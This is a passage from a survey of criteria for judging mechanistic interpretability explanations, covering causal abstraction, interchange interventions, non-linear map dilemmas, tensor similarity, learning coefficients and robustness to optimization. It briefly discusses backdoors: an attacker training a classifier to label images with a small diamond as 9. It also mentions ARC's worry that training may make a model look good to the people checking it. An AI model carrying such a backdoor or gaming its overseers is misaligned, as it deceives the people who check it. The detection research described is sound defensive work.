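They also object to methods that give each component a single score. For the input (1, 2, 3), h₁ and h₂ each add 3 to the first network's output. If zeros replace absent neurons, both have a Shapley value of 3, although one neuron computes a sum and the other copies a number.

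In a realistic test, Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A model based on BERT reached 88% accuracy, and a simpler recurrent model reached 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed a tree-shaped logical algorithm that solves the task, but they revealed no such structure in the recurrent model.

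### Finding the variables

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that checks whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Psychologists had proposed an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating a layer's activation space.

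They found the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which changes of variables preserve every possible abstraction. Suppose an analyst has assigned a block of variables to each concept. The analyst can recode the values within a block in any reversible way, and can reorder the variables, as long as the analyst updates the list of which block goes with which concept. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every other reversible recoding breaks at least one possible abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

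Their example has two binary variables, which can be pictured as two switches. An analyst replaces the first switch's state with a variable that records whether the switches differ. Turning the first switch off now means copying the second switch's state into the new variable, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. The choice of blocks therefore still matters, but the choice of coordinates within each block does not.

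### Too many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets these standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the two-switch task. The network was small enough to search the possible circuits one by one.

Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. They also started from algorithms, using interchange interventions to look for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two XOR formulas.

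| What they counted | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings of those circuits | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Placements of the two algorithms in the network | 159 |

The largest number is not strong evidence against causal abstraction, because a logic-gate reading only had to be consistent with the neurons' activations, not predict the effects of swaps. The 159 placements did pass the swap test, and they included both algorithms.

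Some of the 85 circuits may reflect redundancy rather than conflicting explanations. In the OR network from the section on Shapley values, each component is a perfect circuit by itself, and the full explanation is that either is enough. A stricter test, such as the adversarial ablation of Bushnaq and colleagues, might also reject circuits that work only when everything else is off. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy does not fully implement causal abstraction, which would require accounting for all the network's states.

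The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this result is weak evidence about large models.

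Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations.

### Maps that do the work themselves

A more serious problem arises when researchers allow any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, under five assumptions:

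- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives each input its own activation vector.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If an activation vector identifies its input, it contains everything needed to calculate the algorithm's variables, so the map can calculate them itself. After a swap, the map only has to return some activation vector that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm then fits perfectly even if the network never carries out the algorithm's steps.

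Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names. When the map was a reversible neural network, interchange accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, makes a good fit informative again. An eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint of Pythia-410M, including those before the model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A linear map's fit improved along with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

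Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn one that generalizes.

Researchers restricted to linear maps could miss any variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. As of 2025, they knew of no non-linear representation of a causal variable found in a pretrained large language model.

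### A rotation can mislead too

Even linear maps can create a match. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. This is not surprising, because a rotation in 1,000 dimensions has about 500,000 adjustable parameters.

Another version of the adding network shows how a rotation can mislead without any training. Let

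h₁ = x + y + z

h₂ = x + y − z

and let the output be h₁ alone. The network adds all three numbers in one step, and h₂ has no effect. A 45-degree rotation of the two neurons gives one direction proportional to x + y and another proportional to z. For (1, 2, 3), the neurons' values are 6 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3. Copying the x + y direction from the second run into the first changes the values to 12 and 6, so the output is 12, exactly as the two-step algorithm predicts. All other swaps pass as well, although the network has a separate value for x + y only because of a neuron that does nothing.

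Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about such cases. Critics of distributed alignment search warned that an intervention can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the method answered that the explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network. Both sides are right about the adding network, because the two-step algorithm correctly predicts every swap along the rotated directions but wrongly implies that the network needs h₂.

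### When are two interpretations the same?

If many interpretations fit one network, comparing whole families of networks may be more useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It also proposes a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is.

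To compute the *congruity* of two models, researchers first alter parts of each model that do not affect the task, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. Activations count as similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other. Congruity is 0 if variants of the same model are always more similar. It is 1 if this is true only half the time, in which case the two models are indistinguishable by this measure.

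Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

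They also compared language models on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

The method does not avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised, because it also relies on linear maps. It uses interventions to produce the variants, but it then compares their activations, which shows only similarity. For the language models, Sun and Toneva also needed circuits that other researchers had already found.

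Their theory does clarify what makes an interpretation informative through *interpretive compression*, which measures how widely the networks that implement an interpretation can differ. The interpretation "It gives the right answers" is very short and fits every successful network, so it doesn't explain how any of them works. A full list of weights fits only one network but doesn't simplify it.

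### What an intervention leaves open

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long debated what interventions can show. In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drew on that experience to propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
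3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the components' roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the original choice of parts.

They add that all five depend on how researchers take their measurements.

The third principle limits what ablation can establish. When experimenters temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down immediately, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its effect does not show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues compare this with how later components partly compensate for the loss of some attention heads. They recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which other quantities an intervention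 should and should not change. Interchange interventions fit this advice better than ablations because the algorithm predicts a specific new output for every swap.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also consider support for intervention a key virtue of an explanation, but they reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists can explain a neuron's firing by its ion channels, or treat the firing as a basic step in a larger mechanism, and neither level is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, feature splitting in SAEs is not necessarily a defect, since broad features may suit one purpose and narrow ones another.

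### Simplicity as a second criterion

Advocates of intervention also have reasons to value simplicity. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for comparing pairs except on one input, where it treats two different objects as equal. A longer algorithm with a special exception for that input would fit the network perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that researchers may still prefer the simpler algorithm, because it lets them say that the network made a mistake. They also suggest that routinely choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

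*Evaluating Explanations* gives simplicity a more formal place. Its authors are Louis Jaburi and Kola Ayonrinde, who also led the work on description length for SAEs. They require an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. Explanations that meet these conditions then compete on their *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues most important for this choice:

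- **Simplicity.** They distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
- **Fruitfulness.** The explanation succeeds on data that were not available when someone proposed it. The non-linear map that failed on new names lacked this virtue.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to the explanation E would increase log P(data | E) − k(E), where k(E) is its complexity.

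If k is the description length in bits and the logarithm is base 2, the last formula is the negative of the MDL total. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit would shorten the total description. The causal camp's second criterion can therefore be the same quantity that Ayonrinde and colleagues used to compare SAEs, as long as the data include the results of interventions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that a network is already a causal model of itself. Without a preference for simplicity, a researcher could offer the whole network as its own explanation, and it would pass every swap. Simplicity matters just as much in choosing the map between a network and an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compare their dilemma to an older debate about probes, where some researchers responded to overly powerful probes by using description length. Researchers could similarly count the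 bits needed to state the map, so that a map complicated enough to solve the task itself would lose its advantage.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues do not include simplicity in their five principles, although they describe the field's goal as explaining networks "succinctly". Their search for what stays the same is still compatible with simplicity, because one description of many networks can be much shorter than a separate description of each.

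Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. They ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments. Minimum description length (MDL) does not require such a sharp cutoff. If description lengths stand for prior probabilities, an explanation that is one bit shorter is only twice as probable, while one 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable. Researchers can then use simplicity to rule out very complicated explanations, and further interventions to choose among the several short ones that remain. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity.

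## What an imported formalism would have to achieve

Researchers who disagree about how to measure simplicity also disagree about what a formal criterion should achieve. Their arguments concern six questions about the quantity a criterion defines: whether it has a definite value for a real network, whether it stays the same under changes that make no difference, whether it predicts anything, whether it improves on simpler measurements, whether it can be computed reliably at scale, and whether it still works when someone optimizes against it.

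### What theorists want

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader list of requirements. It argues that a theory of training is emerging that will resemble a branch of physics, and that this theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" here means derived from the rules of training, and "humble" means explicit about where the theory stops working.

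Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative. Its researchers assume that features are directions, that features and circuits are located in particular components, that each feature or circuit matters on only a small share of inputs, and that networks build complex computations from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out when each assumption holds. Their open questions include how to define a feature formally and how to measure whether two models have learned similar representations.

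They think the view of learning as compression is probably right, but that its supporters still have to explain how architecture and training produce the compression. They see singular learning theory as having the same goal as their work but using different tools. Their own theory would mainly predict averages and other aggregate quantities, and they accept that it would be too low-level to explain what a feature means. Researchers would therefore still need a criterion for explanations of particular networks.

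### Is the quantity defined for the network as it runs?

A precisely defined quantity can still have no useful value for an actual network. Saxe and colleagues made this objection to the information-bottleneck experiments, because mutual information was infinite or constant without binning or added noise. Other criteria require something else that is missing. Belief states require a known process that generates English text, renormalization requires a distance between neurons, and the Shapley value requires replacements for absent components.

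Some researchers want a measure that does not depend on the inputs a network normally receives, which is why Mattsson and colleagues used random activations. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that a measure of similarity between models should not depend on sampled data, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave only on particular inputs (a *backdoor*). Backdoors are a good reason to cover more inputs, but they do not justify measuring with bins that play no part in the network's computation.

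Researchers can settle such disputes by building the missing property into the network, as Goldfeld and colleagues did with noise and Lorenzen and colleagues did with activations limited to 256 values. Otherwise, they can show that their conclusion holds for every reasonable choice of bins, noise or replacement.

### Does it ignore changes that alter nothing, yet register differences in mechanism?

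Consider a network with one hidden neuron:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

With weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), the output at x = 1 is 6. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 gives (20, 0.3), which leaves the output unchanged for every x. The derivatives of the output at x = 1 with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂ and w₁, so the squared gradient rises from 3² + 2² = 13 to 0.3² + 20² = 400.09. Someone who used it to measure importance would conclude that the weights had become about 31 times as important.

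| Measurement | Weights (2, 3) | Weights (20, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 13 | 400.09 |
| Squared gradient, with each derivative multiplied by its weight | 72 | 72 |
| Information about x in the hidden activation, with bins of width 1 | 1 bit | 4.32 bits |
| Drop in output when the hidden activation is set to zero | 6 | 6 |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ½ |

The information calculation assumes that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Depending on the first weight, the activation then ranges from 0 to 2 and fills two bins of width 1, or ranges from 0 to 20 and fills twenty. Dividing each activation's own range into a fixed number of bins would remove this difference. Ablation passes because the second weight undoes the change in the first. The local learning coefficient (LLC) passes because, if the target at x = 1 is 6, the loss constrains only the product of the two weights.

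An *estimate* of the LLC can still change. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature in the steepest direction equals the squared gradient. With the sampling threshold γ/nβ set to 13, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of about 0.25 for the first pair of weights and 0.48 for the second. The two estimates would be equal if each weight moved in proportion to its size.

Scaling by weight size only partly fixes the problem. Suppose the network is linear and has a second hidden neuron whose weights are all zero. An engineer can rotate the two hidden activations by 45 degrees and adjust the weights on both sides without changing the output. The plain squared gradient stays at 13, but the weight-scaled version falls from 72 to 36. A researcher therefore has to list the changes that preserve the output of a given architecture and check whether the measure stays the same under each.

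Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a measure that ignores all such changes. They replace the usual nonlinear functions with products of linear ones, which makes the network a polynomial. From two networks' polynomials, they calculate how well the outputs agree on average over random Gaussian inputs. This *tensor similarity* is 1 exactly when one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Tensor similarity revealed the change without any pictures, while comparing outputs on pictures without the diamond did not.

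They accept that this requires a modified architecture. Ordinary networks do not appear to allow a measure that is independent of data, unaffected by harmless changes and practical to compute. Their definition of "the same" also has a drawback in language models. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a logit 1 higher than the other, its probability is 73%. Doubling the logits raises this to 88%, but tensor similarity stays at 1.

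A more basic disagreement is about mechanism. The two adding networks from the previous section always give equal outputs, so their tensor similarity is 1, although an interchange intervention distinguishes them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues consider this score correct, because they do not want it to depend on where in a network a mechanism is located. For supporters of causal abstraction, the score leaves out what they most want to know. Sun and Toneva compare networks only relative to a chosen level of detail, and argue that defining equivalence without one leads to pathological results.

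Researchers have to choose which differences should count, because experiments can't determine this. They can then use hand-built networks with known algorithms, like those of Sun and Toneva, to test whether a measure detects those differences.

### Does it predict interventions or unseen behaviour?

This requirement has broad support. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field by the four conditions in *Evaluating Explanations*, which include testable predictions.

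Belief states and singular learning theory have some of the best records here. Researchers calculated the belief-state fractal before they looked for it, and Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose data that changed which rule a network learned. The networks in both cases were small. By contrast, Shapley values cannot reliably predict the effect of steering, because of a result that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

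The dispute is over how much a successful prediction proves. Mike Winer of ARC explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC tries never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to believe that the average loss is low, and a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is no reason to expect it on others. ARC is this strict because training may have optimized a model to look good to the people checking it.

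By that standard, even a long series of correct predictions about swaps would not be enough. The standard is too demanding for most purposes, but perfect scores can mislead: Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map had them until the test sentences contained new names. A fairer test than repeating similar swaps would be for one group to publish its predictions and another to choose the inputs and interventions.

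### Does it add to simpler measurements?

Several of the borrowed criteria do poorly when researchers make this comparison. In Ji and colleagues' study of Pythia-1B, the LLC estimate hardly differed from one based on curvature alone. Jerpelea's probe for belief states scored nearly as well on a model trained without examples of the hidden variable moving as it should. The Shapley value did better, as Ghorbani and Zou used it to find critical filters that a gradient-based ranking missed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, however, did not compare synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers.

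Jacob Hilton and Dmitry Vaintrob disagreed about a related standard in the discussion of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*. Hilton wrote that mechanistic interpretability had done very little to beat baselines at practical tasks. Vaintrob agreed but thought this was the wrong way to measure progress, because by that measure Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used the theory of evolution to improve crops. Vaintrob would instead ask whether the field had improved understanding of how networks work, or made principled predictions that could prove wrong.

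Vaintrob's standard is reasonable for a young science, but less so for a single measurement. If a researcher recommends the LLC or a synergy score for finding important heads, readers can fairly ask whether ablation finds them sooner. The researcher could answer by reporting ablation scores for the same heads, using the same amount of compute.

### Can it be computed at scale with known error?

Calculating most of these criteria exactly is infeasible in a large network, so researchers estimate them by sampling. The typical error of a sample average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. The LLC is harder still to estimate because the usual sampler is not guaranteed to converge.

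ARC is looking for ways to use a network's structure to make better estimates than sampling. One of its methods starts with the input distribution and calculates summary statistics, such as means and variances, layer by layer. For MLPs with Gaussian inputs, this method estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling when the error is averaged over randomly chosen weights.

Winer illustrates the idea with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 10,000 numbers and their scores add up to 100. Sampling estimates the average as 100/10,000, or 0.01. ARC's method assumes that unchecked scores are as likely to be +1 as −1 and unrelated to the checked ones, so it divides the 100 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.0000001. If the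 scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, and the sampling estimate is hundreds of times less accurate than ARC's. If they don't, ARC's estimate could be badly wrong until someone points out the pattern.

Trained weights are full of such patterns. Winer's best guess is that researchers should describe them with a kind of compression. A very short program can describe AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The program needs only the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But running it means repeating all of the training, so a useful description might also need longer programs that run faster. This kind of compression resembles minimum description length with a limit on computing time. Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

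There may also be a limit on what anyone can learn from a trained model's weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal, at least to an observer with realistic computing power. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing them would reveal no more than running the model. ARC therefore plans to watch for structure forming during training. This is an argument for criteria that researchers can apply throughout training, provided the measurements are reliable.

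Researchers differ on how much priority to give known error. Simon and colleagues note that the theory they describe favours accurate predictions for average cases over rigorous worst-case bounds, while Greenspan and colleagues want bounds. Both groups would benefit from tests on networks small enough for an exact answer, repeated at increasing sizes to see whether the error grows.

### Does it hold when someone optimizes against it?

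In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth argues that safety researchers need formulas that still work when optimized, because of *Goodhart's law*, by which a proxy for what people want stops being a good one once someone optimizes it. Wentworth retells a story in which planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got huge, useless ones.

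Wentworth offers mutual information as a counterexample to the idea that every formula must fail in this way. Engineers who want to stop a device's stray radio signals from leaking its secrets cannot rely on zero correlation between the two. If the signal is +1 or −1 at random when a secret bit is 0, and +2 or −2 at random when it is 1, the correlation is zero but the signal's strength reveals the bit. If the *mutual information* is zero, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secrets from the signals, however they are analyzed.

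Wentworth calls a formula this robust the "True Name" of a concept. The "acid test" is to show, by both proof and experiment, that anything satisfying the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

Even in this example, the guarantee covers only what the formula describes. If the radio signal records whether the secret bit differs from a random bit in the power supply, an eavesdropper who measures only the signal learns nothing, but one who measures both learns the secret. Engineers would have to include the power supply in the calculation. They also cannot prove from a finite number of measurements that the mutual information is exactly zero. An error is not a serious problem if it is small everywhere. When a score is always within 0.1 of the true value, the highest-scoring option is at most 0.2 worse than the best. The danger is a score that is accurate for ordinary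 networks but far off for unusual ones.

For neural networks, the definition of mutual information may be robust, but the usual estimates are not. Rescaling the one-neuron network above raised the fixed-bin estimate without changing what the network computes. An optimizer rewarded for a higher estimate could do the same, and it could similarly exploit any other measure that responds to changes that don't affect the computation.

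Wentworth, ARC, and Greenspan and colleagues all want criteria that withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose decomposition failed under a long adversarial search, argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Vaintrob agrees that robustness is necessary but says a robust theory can still make assumptions. An assumption that some parameter is exactly zero fails after the slightest change, but others, such as the one that makes renormalization work in physics, survive any sufficiently small change. Vaintrob expects theories based on these more durable assumptions to be more useful than theories of arbitrary systems.

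A direct test would be to train networks to improve a score, then use separate interventions to check whether the property the score is supposed to measure also improves. Most of the borrowed criteria have not yet been tested this way.

### Fitting the mathematics to the network

A formalism could also fail because researchers adopted it too early. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* (Spencer Becker-Kahn, 2023) defends patience with abstract work by comparing it to algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. The subject begins with intuitive ideas, such as that a shape can have room for a sphere but not for the solid ball inside it. Making these ideas rigorous starts with dull details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle so that it respects the order of the corners. The resulting tools work on shapes nobody has studied before.

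On this view, looking remote from large language models does not count against early theory. Becker-Kahn expects that many early guesses will lead nowhere and that the work will take experienced researchers many years. Becker-Kahn compares the work to mathematical physics, but notes that nature may suit mathematical description in a way that a trained network does not. One reader replied that networks are as natural as anything else and that existing mathematics might be enough.

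Vaintrob criticized the order in which ARC did its work. ARC had based a large plan for AI safety on heuristic arguments, which start from the same presumption of independence as surprise accounting. Vaintrob found these arguments useful but saw little evidence that they should be the plan's foundation. Vaintrob asked which independence assumption would suit the random texture of a cat's fur in an image classifier, and said that ARC had no guess. In physics, by contrast, researchers observed universality first and developed renormalization from there. Hilton called Vaintrob's critique probably the best of the agenda so far. Hilton still defended the search for a mathematical account of explanations, but conceded that ARC had focused too much on one specific version.

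The same criticism applies to several of the borrowed criteria. Researchers took the assumption of unlimited data from Watanabe's theorems, the idea of neighbouring spins from the physics of magnets, and the requirement to divide a fixed total from game theory. Each became a main point of dispute. Belief states did better in experiments, partly because researchers chose data that met the theory's assumptions, but for the same reason the results are weaker evidence about natural text.

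The table compares the main criteria on the six questions. "Untested" means that the studies of a criterion provide no direct evidence.

| Criterion | Defined as the network runs? | Ignores harmless changes, registers mechanism? | Predicts? | Adds to simpler measures? | Computable with known error? | Survives optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | Needs bins or noise | Exact value ignores them; misses mechanism | Benchmark scores, moderately | Unclear | Cheap, error unknown | Estimates do not |
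| Description length | Needs a chosen code | Depends on the code | Some ablations and edits | Reduces feature splitting | Yes, for a fixed code | Failed long attacks |
| Synergy | No agreed definition | Depends on the parts | Finds some important heads | Key control missing | Only for a few sources | Untested |
| Belief states | Needs a known data process | Ignores rescaling; probes miss mechanism | Yes, in small networks | Yes, in small networks | Only for known processes | Untested |
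| Natural latents | Needs chosen observations | Ignores recoding; misses mechanism | Untested | Untested | Error bounds, no tested method | Untested |
| Shapley value | Needs replacements | Ignores rescaling; merges AND with OR | Removal, not steering | Sometimes | By slow sampling | Untested |
| Renormalization | Needs a distance | Depends on units | One toy task | Unclear | No | A goal so far |
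| Local learning coefficient | Yes, as a limit | Ignores rescaling; misses stronger use | Which rule a small network learns | Little beyond curvature | Sampler unreliable | Untested |
| Causal abstraction | Needs a chosen map | Yes, with a simple map | Yes, for swaps | Separates networks with equal outputs | By sampling swaps | Not with unrestricted maps |
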